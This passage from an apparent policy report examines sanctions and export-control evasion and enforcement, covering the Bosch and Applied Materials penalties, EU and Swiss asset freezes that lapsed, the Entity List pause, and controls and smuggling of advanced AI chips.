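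BIS treats the whole affair as a legal mistake. That is surprising for a company that had applied for more than 1,100 export licences, but nothing in the order shows that the staff knew their test was wrong.

### German sensors for Huawei

BIS could stop Applied Materials because its machines were American. A listed company can also buy from factories in Germany or Taiwan whose products contain few or no American parts. BIS covers some of these products with the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a factory makes a product rather than what it contains.

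The version that BIS applied to Huawei from 17 August 2020 requires a licence when two conditions hold:

- the seller knows that a listed Huawei company is a party to the deal, for instance as buyer, intermediary or end user;
- the product comes from a foreign plant where the plant itself, or a major component of it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software.

Bosch Sensortec, a German subsidiary of the engineering group Robert Bosch, makes small sensors that detect things such as motion and air pressure. For most of the models in the case, it used epitaxy machines, which grow thin layers of silicon on a wafer. The machines' supplier was not American, but it had made them with American technology of the specified kind. The machines were a major component of the German plant, so the sensors needed an American licence to go to Huawei. Specified equipment counts if the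 manufacturer uses it at any stage of production, including testing.

The rule also covers software. A car security program from another Bosch subsidiary, ETAS, fell under the rule because ETAS tested each release on microcontrollers derived from American technology.

None of these products was sensitive. All were classified as EAR99, the residual category that includes everyday items such as cable ties. BIS reviewed licence applications for technology below the 5G level case by case, so Bosch might have obtained licences for some of the sales if it had applied.

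Bosch Sensortec did not ask because a compliance employee in Germany had emailed it on 25 August 2020, eight days after the rule took effect, to say that its products were unaffected if they had less than 25% American content and none of that content was of certain controlled types. The employee had confused the foreign direct product rule with the de minimis rule. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees at the time, but its American export control team consisted mainly of two people, one of whom also handled customs and tariffs.

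Over the next four years at least five other sources gave Bosch reason to doubt the email. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) sets them out:

- In September 2020 a company that assembled and tested chips for Bosch Sensortec wrote that its work might bring the products under the rule. When Bosch Sensortec sent back a general assurance, it wrote again to say that the assurance missed the point.
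- In the same month an American colleague asked about the production equipment. A senior manager replied that the products were not affected and that he or she needed "every minute I can spare the team" because of the chip shortage.
- In February 2021 the maker of the epitaxy machines asked for a certificate. A second compliance employee gave the correct advice, but the manager circulated the old email and the factory signed.
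- In May 2023 an employee passed on guidance that Bosch's American team had given to another part of the group. The manager asked for a meeting in person, and BIS found no sign of any follow-up.
- In June 2023 a prospective supplier refused to let its chips go to Huawei, and pointed out that BIS had just fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million. Bosch's staff took this for the supplier's internal policy and decided that it was unsuitable.

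Bosch also had a computer block on Huawei orders, but its staff kept lifting it, relying on the same advice. Cadence's system stopped sales to newly listed customers but let three of them, including Huawei and SMIC, keep downloading software. Most of that software was useless without the keys that Cadence withheld.

The last of the five warnings suggests that the Seagate penalty made one supplier careful but did not deter its customer, which had read the same news. The certificates show that even companies several steps removed from the US government were asking their customers about Huawei. Awareness of the rule had spread along the supply chain, but a manager who had been told there was no problem did not act on it.

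From September 2020 to September 2024, two Bosch subsidiaries made 109 illegal sales worth $72.4 million, earning a pre-tax profit of $11.4 million. In June 2026 BIS set a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the goods, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) closed its inquiry on condition that Bosch give up the profit. Each agency credited what Bosch paid the other, so the total stayed at $36.2 million, a little over three times the profit.

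Applied Materials also misread the law, and it paid four times as much per dollar of goods. The obvious difference is that Bosch reported itself. Bosch also cooperated with investigators and added 66 people to its compliance staff. It called the violations "unintentional", according to Freifeld at Reuters. If so, the prospect of a larger fine would not have deterred them, though it might have led Bosch to hire a third export control specialist in 2020.

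### Years from conduct to penalty

| Case | First charged act | Last charged act | Penalty | Years from first act | Years from last act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | September 2015 | February 2021 | July 2025 | 9.8 | 4.5 |
| GVA Capital | December 2018 | May 2021 | June 2025 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Applied Materials | November 2020 | July 2022 | February 2026 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Bosch | September 2020 | September 2024 | June 2026 | 5.8 | 1.7 |

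(The Cadence dates leave out the downloads, which continued until December 2021. The GVA Capital dates cover only its dealings with Kerimov's money. OFAC also penalised the firm for 28 later months in which it had not fully answered a subpoena.)

The listed party's benefit usually ended well before the penalty. Cadence cut off CSCC in 2020, and OFAC blocked Heritage Trust three years before it fined GVA Capital. Denial depends on how long the supply lasted, which was about five years for the university, four for Huawei's sensors and fifteen months for SMIC's implanters. All three periods were longer than the year the invented front company in the enforcement model took to earn a large profit. The delay before the penalty matters more for deterrence. By the time Cadence settled, several managers in BIS's account had left the company.

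Three of the four arrangements also began before the listing they evaded. CSCC had been a Cadence customer since 2002. Heritage Trust was nine months old when OFAC listed Kerimov, and Applied Materials was planning its Korean route months before BIS acted against SMIC. It is not clear that anyone created the first two with sanctions in mind. But an alias that is already a customer needs no setup and does not look new, so exporters who suspect only recently registered companies would not have questioned CSCC.

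### Why the files cannot give a rate of evasion

These four cases came to light in different ways. Bosch confessed. Cadence's lawyers noticed the connection during a review, though the company did not volunteer it to prosecutors. OFAC learned of an imminent share transfer. Arrangements that are never exposed produce no enforcement cases. Published cases can therefore show that a method exists and has worked for years, but they can't show how many violations occur, since ten cases could come from twelve violations or a thousand.

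Enforcement cases also give a distorted picture of who breaks the rules. Suppose large manufacturers commit 100 violations and small resellers commit 1,000, and the government catches 20% of the manufacturers' violations but only 1% of the resellers'. The files will contain 20 cases against manufacturers and 10 against resellers, so manufacturers will look like the main problem even though they committed only about 9% of the violations. The true figures are unknown, but an error in this direction is plausible. A manufacturer keeps records, has assets to lose and wants to go on exporting, so it has strong reasons to cooperate and settle, while a reseller can close. The prediction that listed buyers will prefer small resellers may well be right even though the best-documented cases involve well-known companies.

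The length of the schemes in published cases is misleading too. If a scheme has a 1% chance of exposure each month, one that lasts three months has a 3% chance of being found while it is running, and one that lasts five years has a 45% chance, so the published cases will include too many long schemes. But they leave out schemes that are still running and those that prosecutors discovered too late to charge. Cadence agreed to pause the time limit for prosecution. These errors bias the apparent length of schemes in opposite directions, and nobody can say which is larger.

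Finally, enforcement cases reflect where the government chooses to look. Miller & Chevalier note that in 2025 and early 2026 BIS concentrated on semiconductors and high-performance computing, and on companies that misread its more complicated rules. The three export cases fit that description. This focus would produce a run of chip cases even if evasion were just as common in aircraft parts, and the same caution applies to prosecutions for smuggling AI chips. Likewise, a jump in penalties from one year to the next may reflect more violations or more investigators.

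To estimate the rate of evasion, BIS would have to pick shipments at random and trace each one to whoever is using the goods. Investigators would then spend most of their time on honest customers, which is a lot to ask when BIS says it already has more leads than it can follow.

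## Freezes that lapsed: the historical and legal record

The suppliers in the enforcement cases broke controls that were still in force, but a listed party can also wait for a control to end. When a freeze ends, the owner gets the money back unless a court has confiscated it first, which usually requires proof of a crime. A government can freeze an account within hours, but some have failed to produce that proof after twenty years.

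| Case | Freeze in force | How it ended | What became of the assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobutu (Switzerland) | 1997–2009 | Time limit for prosecution passed | Went to his heirs |
| Duvalier (Switzerland) | 1986–2013 | Court order under a new law | Confiscated |
| Mubarak family (EU) | 2011–2021 | Repeal after weak prosecutions and a court defeat | Released |
| Kadi (EU) | 2001–2012 | UN removal, after two annulments | Released |
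| Yanukovych's circle (EU) | From 2014 | Annulments and non-renewals, one by one | Released for some; Yanukovych listed again on other grounds |
| En+ and Rusal (US) | 2018–2019 | Negotiated settlement | Companies freed, main owner still blocked |
| Usmanov and Fridman (EU) | 2022–2026 | Dropped to save the rest of the list | Released, except under other countries' freezes |

A list can also decay through neglect. That has no row in the table because nothing formally ends.

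### Prosecutions that ran out of time

Switzerland froze the accounts of Mobutu Sese Seko, the president of Zaire, in May 1997, as rebels drove him from power. It found only about 8 million francs of a fortune commonly estimated in the billions. To confiscate the money, the Swiss needed the new Congolese government to prosecute Mobutu's circle or show where the money had come from, but it did neither to their satisfaction. The Swiss cabinet, the Federal Council, extended the freeze for several years under its constitutional power over foreign affairs.

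In 2009 Swiss federal prosecutors declined to open a case of their own, and in July the Federal Criminal Court agreed that the time limit had passed. The money went to Mobutu's heirs. One of his sons was a deputy prime minister in Kinshasa at the time, which may help explain why the Congolese state did not press its claim harder.

Switzerland nearly lost the Duvalier money in the same way. Jean-Claude Duvalier fled Haiti in February 1986, and the Swiss froze roughly 6 million francs linked to his family that year. Haiti's request for legal assistance produced no result, so the Federal Council took over the freeze in 2002. On 12 January 2010 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that the 15-year limit for prosecuting the alleged offence, taking part in a criminal organisation, had expired by 2001. The judgment became public three weeks later, and the Federal Council froze the money again that day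 while parliament worked on a new law.

That law, often called the Duvalier Act, took effect in February 2011. It let the Swiss government sue for the assets without convicting their owner. Judges had to presume that a fortune was illicit if it had grown extraordinarily while its owner held office in a notoriously corrupt state. The owner could not use an expired criminal time limit as a defense. The Federal Administrative Court ordered confiscation in September 2013, more than 27 years after Duvalier fled.

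Switzerland replaced the Duvalier Act in 2016 with a broader statute, the Foreign Illicit Assets Act. Under it, a freeze that supports a foreign prosecution lasts up to four years. The Federal Council can then extend it a year at a time, to a maximum of ten years, if the foreign state is willing to cooperate. The government's freeze on the assets of former Tunisian president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's circle reached the ten-year limit and ended in January 2021, although accounts in pending legal-assistance cases stayed blocked.

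The Act also lets the Federal Council freeze money in order to sue for it when the foreign state cannot carry out a prosecution. The Council used this power in May 2022 to freeze more than 100 million francs linked to Yuriy Ivanyushchenko, an associate of Ukraine's former president Viktor Yanukovych.

The EU had no comparable way to confiscate assets when it froze those of 19 Egyptians in March 2011, a month after Hosni Mubarak resigned as president. It listed them, including Mubarak, his wife and his sons, because Egypt held them responsible for misappropriating state funds. The freeze therefore depended on how well the Egyptian courts handled the cases. The courts convicted Mubarak and his two sons of diverting money meant for presidential palaces, a judgment that became final in January 2016. Other cases ended in acquittals or settlements.

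In December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice annulled several of the Mubarak family's listings. The court ruled that the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments adopt sanctions, had not checked whether Egypt had respected the family's right to defend themselves. Mubarak had died that February. In March 2021 the Council repealed the whole sanctions regime, saying it had served its purpose. The sanctions were meant to help Egypt recover stolen money, but the repeal gave the people on the list access to whatever was still frozen.

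Switzerland had frozen a larger known sum, about 700 million francs, on the day Mubarak lost power. The Swiss government ended that freeze in 2017. Swiss prosecutors kept about 400 million francs blocked for their own investigation until April 2022, when they closed the investigation because the information from Egypt did not support the charges.

These freezes all depended on evidence in a country whose courts and politics the freezing government did not control, and a revolution that makes a freeze possible can also leave nobody competent to prosecute. The Duvalier Act reduced what the foreign state had to do, but it put a burden on the owner, who has to prove a lawful origin for money he may have received decades earlier.

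### Annulled for want of reasons or evidence

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent more than a decade on terrorism lists without a criminal conviction. A UN sanctions committee listed him in October 2001 as a suspected financier of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets within days, but neither showed him the evidence.

The Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against Yassin Kadi on 3 September 2008. It accepted that the EU could freeze his assets without warning, because a warning would have let him move his money first. But the EU had to give him reasons afterwards and let a court review them, even though his name had come from the UN Security Council's sanctions list. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct these failings.

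The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again that November. This time the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the listing in September 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in July 2013. The Court of Justice held that a listing needs at least one stated reason with a sufficiently solid factual basis, and found that none of the reasons against Kadi had one. The UN had already removed him from its own list in October 2012.

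The two judgments in *Kadi* had different practical effects. A government can supply a missing statement of reasons in weeks, but it cannot repair a listing if it has no evidence, or none that it is willing to show a judge. Governments often rely on intelligence from an ally, which may refuse to let a court see it, so the evidence requirement will sometimes remove a person who belonged on the list.

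The listings of Yanukovych's circle failed because they relied on evidence from Ukrainian prosecutors. In March 2014, days after he fled Kyiv, the EU froze the assets of Yanukovych and 17 others as people responsible for misappropriating Ukrainian state funds. For some of them, the Council had little more than a letter from the Ukrainian prosecutor's office saying an investigation was under way. In October 2015, the General Court annulled the listing of Andriy Portnov, a former presidential aide, because the letter gave no details of what he was alleged to have done.

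The Council then obtained more detailed letters and, for a time, defended its listings more successfully in court. In December 2018 the Court of Justice raised the standard in a case brought by Mykola Azarov, a former prime minister. It required the Council to verify for itself that Ukraine had respected the suspect's rights, and to say so in its reasons. (The Mubarak judgment applied the same rule to Egypt two years later.) The General Court annulled listings of Yanukovych himself in July 2019 and June 2021.

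Yanukovych's assets stayed frozen anyway because the Council renewed these listings every year. By the time a court annulled one, a newer one had usually replaced it. In August 2022 the EU also listed him and his son Oleksandr under its main Russia programme for undermining Ukraine's territorial integrity, a ground that did not depend on a Ukrainian embezzlement case.

American courts give listed parties less help. OFAC can also list people without warning. A listed person can petition for removal or sue, but judges mostly ask whether OFAC's file contains a reasonable basis for the listing. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that OFAC had violated the rights of an Oregon charity, Al Haramain, by failing to give it adequate reasons, which was much the same complaint that had won Kadi his first case. The court called the error harmless and let the listing stand.

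A company on the Entity List has even less recourse, because the 2018 statute behind the list exempts BIS's decisions from the usual form of judicial review. In 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi successfully challenged its place on a different list, the Defense Department's list of alleged military companies, which carried an investment ban. A judge found the evidence too weak to justify the ban and suspended it, and two months later the department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

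BIS's listings are therefore much less likely than EU ones to end by annulment, which makes them more durable but also makes mistakes harder to correct. A company that BIS has listed in error must rely mainly on persuading the committee that listed it to remove it.

### Bargains over the listing and over something else

OFAC listed Oleg Deripaska and the companies he controlled on 6 April 2018. One of them was Rusal, a subsidiary of the energy group En+ and the largest aluminium producer outside China. Aluminium prices rose by about 30% in two weeks, and European manufacturers feared for their supplies. OFAC repeatedly extended the deadlines for ending business with the companies while it negotiated.

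The settlement cut Deripaska's stake in En+ below half, changed the company's board, and let him vote no more than 35% of the shares, with independent trustees voting the rest of his holding. His dividends had to go into a blocked account. OFAC told Congress in December 2018 that it would remove En+, Rusal and a third company from the sanctions list. The House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 to stop it, but opponents of the removal got 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 they needed, and OFAC removed the companies on 27 January 2019. Deripaska stayed on the list and later lost a lawsuit to get off it.

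The delisting was arguably not a lapse, because OFAC had listed the companies for being owned or controlled by Deripaska, and the settlement was meant to end that control. The main doubt is whether it did. The New York Times reported in January 2019, citing a confidential document, that Deripaska and his allies would together keep a majority of En+ and that the deal freed him from hundreds of millions of dollars of debt. The harm to aluminium buyers also put pressure on OFAC to settle. A listed company whose customers had other suppliers could not have counted on such pressure.

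Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for Chinese minerals, although nothing about the listed companies or their subsidiaries had changed. China suspended some of its own listings in the same negotiations. It had put 16 American entities on its export control list in April 2025 and banned exports of dual-use goods to them. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended the suspension of these controls for two months from 10 November 2026. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China also extended, for the same period, its suspension of a ban on trade with China and new investment there by another 11 American entities.

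China kept more control during its suspension than the United States did. It replaced a ban with a licence requirement, so Chinese companies still have to apply before they deal with the listed American firms. BIS suspended its ownership rule altogether. If the truce collapses, China will have a record of who applied to trade with those firms, while BIS will have no comparable record for many of the affiliates.

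### Russia listings that one government can block

Listings ran for six months at a time under the EU's main programme against people and organisations it holds responsible for undermining Ukraine. All 27 governments had to agree to renew the listings, and they voted on the whole list at once.

Few people paid attention to this rule while the list was short. Interfax-Ukraine's *EU Council extends individual sanctions against Russia due to Ukrainian situation* reports that the renewal of early 2021 covered 177 people and 48 entities. *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), records nearly 2,400 names by March 2025. A year later the EEAS counted around 2,600. A government that threatened to block the renewal was now putting more than ten times as many listings at risk as in early 2021.

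Some governments used the threat of a lapse to get people taken off the EU sanctions list. In March 2025 the Council dropped four living people after Hungary held up the renewal. That September it removed two more people, one of whom was dead. NV's *ЄС на пів року продовжив санкції* relays a journalist's report that Hungary and Slovakia asked for seven Russians to be removed before the renewal of March 2026. Two names came off, and the vote was then unanimous, according to a Politico report cited in Investor.bg's *ЕС удължава санкциите срещу Русия заради войната с Украйна до 15 септември*. Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, the two businessmen Slovakia most wanted removed, stayed on the list that time.

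They came off in September 2026. Usmanov made his fortune in metals and mining, and Fridman co-founded Alfa Group, which owns Russia's largest private bank. The EU had listed both on 28 February 2022, citing their ties to Vladimir Putin, which Usmanov denies. Three governments now had separate reasons to want one or both of them removed:

- Slovakia had been asking for months.
- France wanted Usmanov removed as part of a deal to free prisoners in Azerbaijan, according to Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026). An Azerbaijani diplomat denied that his country had put pressure on France.
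- Luxembourg faced a $16 billion arbitration claim from Fridman over his frozen assets. It argued that removing Usmanov alone would weaken its defence, as diplomats explained in the Reuters report relayed by UNN's *Latvia blocked the lifting of EU sanctions on Usmanov and Fridman* (2026).

None of these reasons was about whether the two men still met the criteria for listing.

The renewal was due by 15 September. Latvia objected to removing Usmanov and Fridman from the list, and the governments moved the deadline to 11.59 p.m. on 22 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026). Latvia was using the same veto, this time to keep names on the list. Its prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, acknowledged that missing the deadline would put the whole list at risk, as Meduza's *Latvia blocks EU sanctions relief for Russian businessmen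 Usmanov and Fridman* (2026) reports.

Latvia gave way on the last afternoon and abstained, which does not break unanimity under EU rules. Diplomats said Belgium and Lithuania would abstain too. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Latvia gives in to France's demands to lift EU sanctions*, the Latvian government announced that France had promised talks on joining its nuclear deterrence initiative and more military support, particularly in air defence. Latvia also said it would impose national sanctions on the two men, which bind only in Latvia.

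In return, the other governments got a renewal of 36 months instead of six, so the remaining listings run until 22 September 2029. The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* identifies two more names that the Council dropped, a former university rector in Crimea and a company linked to a tanker in Russia's "shadow fleet". It puts the number of remaining listings at more than 3,000, though other press accounts still say about 2,600.

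The EU gave up two of its best-known listings in the bargain and probably protected the others. The old system would have given every government six chances over three years to demand a name's removal, while the new one gives it a single chance in 2029. That vote could cover a considerably longer list. Euronews' *EU agrees to sanction 1,600 people and entities linked to Russia's war* (2026) reports that the member states agreed in October 2026 to sanction more than 1,600 people and entities linked to the war. If these are all additions to the same list, the next government to threaten a veto will have more to bargain with.

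### Thirteen months without additions

BIS published no additions to its Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. The list has no expiry date, and BIS did not announce that it had stopped using it. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found that BIS had added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, BIS would have made about eleven rounds of additions during the gap.

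The gap followed an active year in which BIS added 143 entities, in March, September and October 2025, by Miller & Chevalier's count. The law firm attributes BIS's generally slow pace in this period partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Those problems may have delayed some work, but they do not explain why BIS withheld names that had already been through the process.

The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report from June, cites sources who said the interagency committee had approved more than 100 names that the Commerce Department had not published. They included the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT, and companies accused of supplying parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland. The sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties,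 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay, and said it uses many tools every day against "bad actors".

If the sources are right, the pause was closer to an unwritten bargain than to neglect, and Beijing had reason to like it. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, includes a comment that the delay, if true, would help stabilise relations. A government may reasonably decide that steady supplies of rare earths are worth more than a hundred listings. But this pause had no terms or end date for Congress and exporters to judge, as a written suspension would have.

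The existing entries stayed in force throughout. They still matter, since six of BIS's seven enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June were for Entity List violations, according to Koren and Spicher. But buyers change names and intermediaries, so BIS has to keep updating the list. Koren and Spicher cite Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. It took new and seemingly unrelated names in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS amended the entry each time.

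If listed buyers replaced half of their purchasing companies every year, a list with no additions for thirteen and a half months would cover only about 46% of the companies then buying for them. The replacement rate here is invented, since nobody has measured the real one.

The delay also kept information from suppliers. An exporter has probably heard of DeepSeek and can guess that a sale would be risky, but it has no such warning about an obscure drone-parts trader. One of The Straits Times' sources said that listing the lesser-known companies was more important for this reason. BIS can privately warn an individual supplier with an is-informed letter, but the trader can then try another supplier.

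The November 2026 additions were seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including the cloud company Megaspeed, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Even if all seven were among the names that Reuters described, BIS would still have left more than nine-tenths of those names unpublished. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that the decision came amid criticism of how long BIS had taken to act on Megaspeed. Public pressure can evidently end a delay, but it is unlikely to build over companies that the press has not reported on.

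### Should a listing expire?

The best argument for expiry dates is that governments make mistakes and rarely look for them. Without an end date, a name stays on the list until somebody removes it, and the officials who added it have little to gain from reopening the file. Kadi spent eleven years on the UN list. When a listing expires, the government has to decide again whether it still has a case, and the listed person gets a new decision to challenge in court. Governments also catch routine errors during renewal, as in March 2026, when the EU removed five dead people from its Russia list.

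But an expiry date gives power to whoever can prevent renewal, as the removal of Usmanov shows. The blocking government does not need to argue that the person is innocent, and the others may win its consent with a concession unrelated to sanctions. The listed person can therefore lobby for the support of a single determined government, which was all Usmanov needed. Uzbekistan and other Turkic states had spent two years lobbying for him, according to Point.md's *UE prelungește sancțiunile împotriva Rusiei*, which relays Euronews.

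Whether a control lasts depends largely on what happens if nobody agrees. In the EU, a listing lapses if member states don't agree to renew it. The Affiliates Rule is supposed to return automatically when its suspension runs out, so the control survives disagreement, although BIS has already moved the date once. The UN adopted a third arrangement for its al-Qaeda list after the *Kadi* litigation began. In 2009 it created an independent Ombudsperson to examine removal requests. Since 2011, a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or the committee refers the case to the full Security Council. This gives wrongly listed people a way off the list without giving any government a regular chance to threaten the other listings.

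If the EU voted on each name separately but still required unanimity, it would probably make matters worse. France could then have vetoed Usmanov's renewal without risking the other 3,000 listings. Because the governments vote on the list as a whole, a government that wants one name off has to threaten all the others and take the blame if they lapse, which discourages vetoes, though evidently not enough.

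The 36-month renewal weakens the protection that frequent review gave, but it could make court victories more useful. In April 2024 the General Court annulled Fridman's first listings for lack of evidence, but the judgment covered a period that had ended in March 2023, and later renewals kept him on the list. If a case took the same 25 months from listing to judgment now, a 36-month listing would still be running when it ended. The Council could still adopt new reasons in the meantime, as it did with Yanukovych, but it would no longer do so automatically twice a year.

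Russia's central bank had about €210 billion in the EU, and until December 2025 the ban on returning it depended on a unanimous vote every six months. On 12 December the Council removed the need for renewal by adopting a regulation under Article 122 of the EU's founding treaty, which covers severe economic difficulties. The regulation needed only a qualified majority, so Hungary and Slovakia could not block it. The assets now stay where they are until the Council decides that the conditions for releasing them have been met.

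That solved the problem of the veto but led to a legal dispute. Hungary called the move unlawful, and critics object that the EU used an economic emergency power to avoid the unanimity that the treaty requires for foreign policy. The same approach would also be hard to use against named people. The central bank's assets belong to a state, so regular review matters less, because there is no private owner who may have been misidentified, cut ties with the government or died. The legal argument also depends on the size of the sum. The EU could plausibly claim that returning €210 billion to Russia during the war would threaten Europe's economy, but it could hardly claim that about one businessman's assets.

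## Advanced chips: controls by name, headquarters and location

The United States controls advanced chips by how powerful they are, where they are going and where the buyer's parent company is based, as well as by listing named actors. A listing can freeze a bank account, but it does little to stop a chip from passing through several owners in a few weeks, or to stop a company on another continent from using the chip over a network without owning it.

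### Which chips need a licence

BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying numbers and adding up the results. TPP counts how many of these combined steps a chip can do per second at its peak, in trillions, and weights them by the length of the numbers in bits:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The formula includes a 2 because each step is two operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 494.75 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half, so its TPP is the same.

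A data-centre chip falls under the strictest entry on the Commerce Control List if it has 4,800 TPP or more. A chip with 1,600 TPP or more can also qualify if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area) is high enough, because a buyer could otherwise build a powerful system out of many small chips. BIS replaced a limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, with the density test in October 2023, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

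Nvidia had met the earlier limit by selling Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections. It then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under a 2,400 threshold in the new rule. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too. Manufacturers can avoid technical limits by redesigning their products, much as listed companies can avoid name-based controls by registering subsidiaries.

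In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for some chips by introducing case-by-case review for certain exports to China and Macau. The H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, qualifies. Conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to American customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its users so that prohibited parties cannot reach the chips remotely. Exporters still face a presumption of denial for more powerful chips, according to A&O Shearman.

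### Where the parent company is based

A licence requirement for China does not stop a Chinese buyer from taking delivery through a subsidiary registered in Kuala Lumpur. Listing the buyer would not stop this either, because BIS treats a subsidiary as legally distinct. BIS had seen Chinese companies use third countries this way, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), and it widened its rules in October 2023.

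Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoes cover 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The licence requirement therefore applies to a new subsidiary of a Chinese company from the day it is registered, without officials having to identify it. For advanced chips, this headquarters test has much of the effect that the suspended Affiliates Rule would have on Chinese companies on the Entity List.

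Listing a company by name is still useful because it covers goods other than chips and can reach a company whose parent is outside the 22 countries. For example, the headquarters test does not cover a Singaporean firm that buys chips for a Chinese customer if the firm's owners really are Singaporean, so BIS has to rely on another rule or list the firm.

Enforcement of the headquarters test was also in doubt for about a year. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration had adopted in its last days. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* says the older controls remained, including the one on companies with a Chinese parent. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the announcement created an opening for sales to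 Chinese companies outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department said in guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for these companies. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received, and it is unclear how many such chips there were.

### Smuggled hardware

The simplest way to evade the controls is to lie to customs. Between October 2024 and May 2025, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going, and investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China. The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the US Justice Department announced the case that December.

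Prosecutors charged two other men and alleged that one of them used straw buyers, who told suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Thailand. Prosecutors also alleged that workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and that the shipping papers described the chips as ordinary computer parts.

The buyers were in the United States, where an American company can buy an H100 without an export licence, so the Entity List could not have stopped the purchase. The offence occurs later, when the chips leave the country, and the original seller may know nothing about it. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved customers in China, so some of the chips these smugglers dealt in have since become eligible for a licence.

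The number of AI chips smuggled into China is very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nobody can count the chips directly, so they worked from press reports and other public traces of the trade. With a range this wide, the median is only a rough estimate.

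The Financial Times reached a comparable figure by another method. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months, citing sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 33,000 chips, or a rate of some 130,000 a year. The agreement between the two figures is mildly reassuring, although black-market prices vary and both figures depend partly on what traders tell journalists. Nvidia says that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense, because the company provides support only for authorised products.

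At the same assumed price, the $160 million case involved a little over 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the CNAS median for a single year. The periods only partly overlap, but even a very large prosecution seems to account for a small part of the trade.

### A purchase by an unlisted company

Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had stopped supplying it in 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that TSMC had made the processor inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. TSMC reported this to the US government. According to press reports, the processor matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain and not then on the Entity List. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo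 to the Entity List in January 2025.

Officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly three million. An Ascend 910B uses one such processor and its successor, the 910C, uses two, so two million would be enough for a million 910Cs.

Each processor has perhaps a third of the peak performance of an H100, so two million of them roughly match 670,000 H100s. That is between four and five times CNAS's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024, even if every smuggled chip was as powerful as an H100. Huawei would have lost some processors in assembly, and it also needed memory chips that were hard to get. Still, Huawei may have gained more computing power through one customer not named in the controls than all Chinese buyers together gained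 from smuggling that year.

Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so TSMC would not have found it by searching the list. But a contract manufacturer works from the customer's design, so it can see that it is making a large AI processor even if it does not know whom the processor is for. BIS used this fact in its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Manufacturers must now presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest export control entry unless they can show otherwise. BIS (2026) lists three ways to do so, which depend on an approved designer, an approved packaging company or a designer that meets set criteria.

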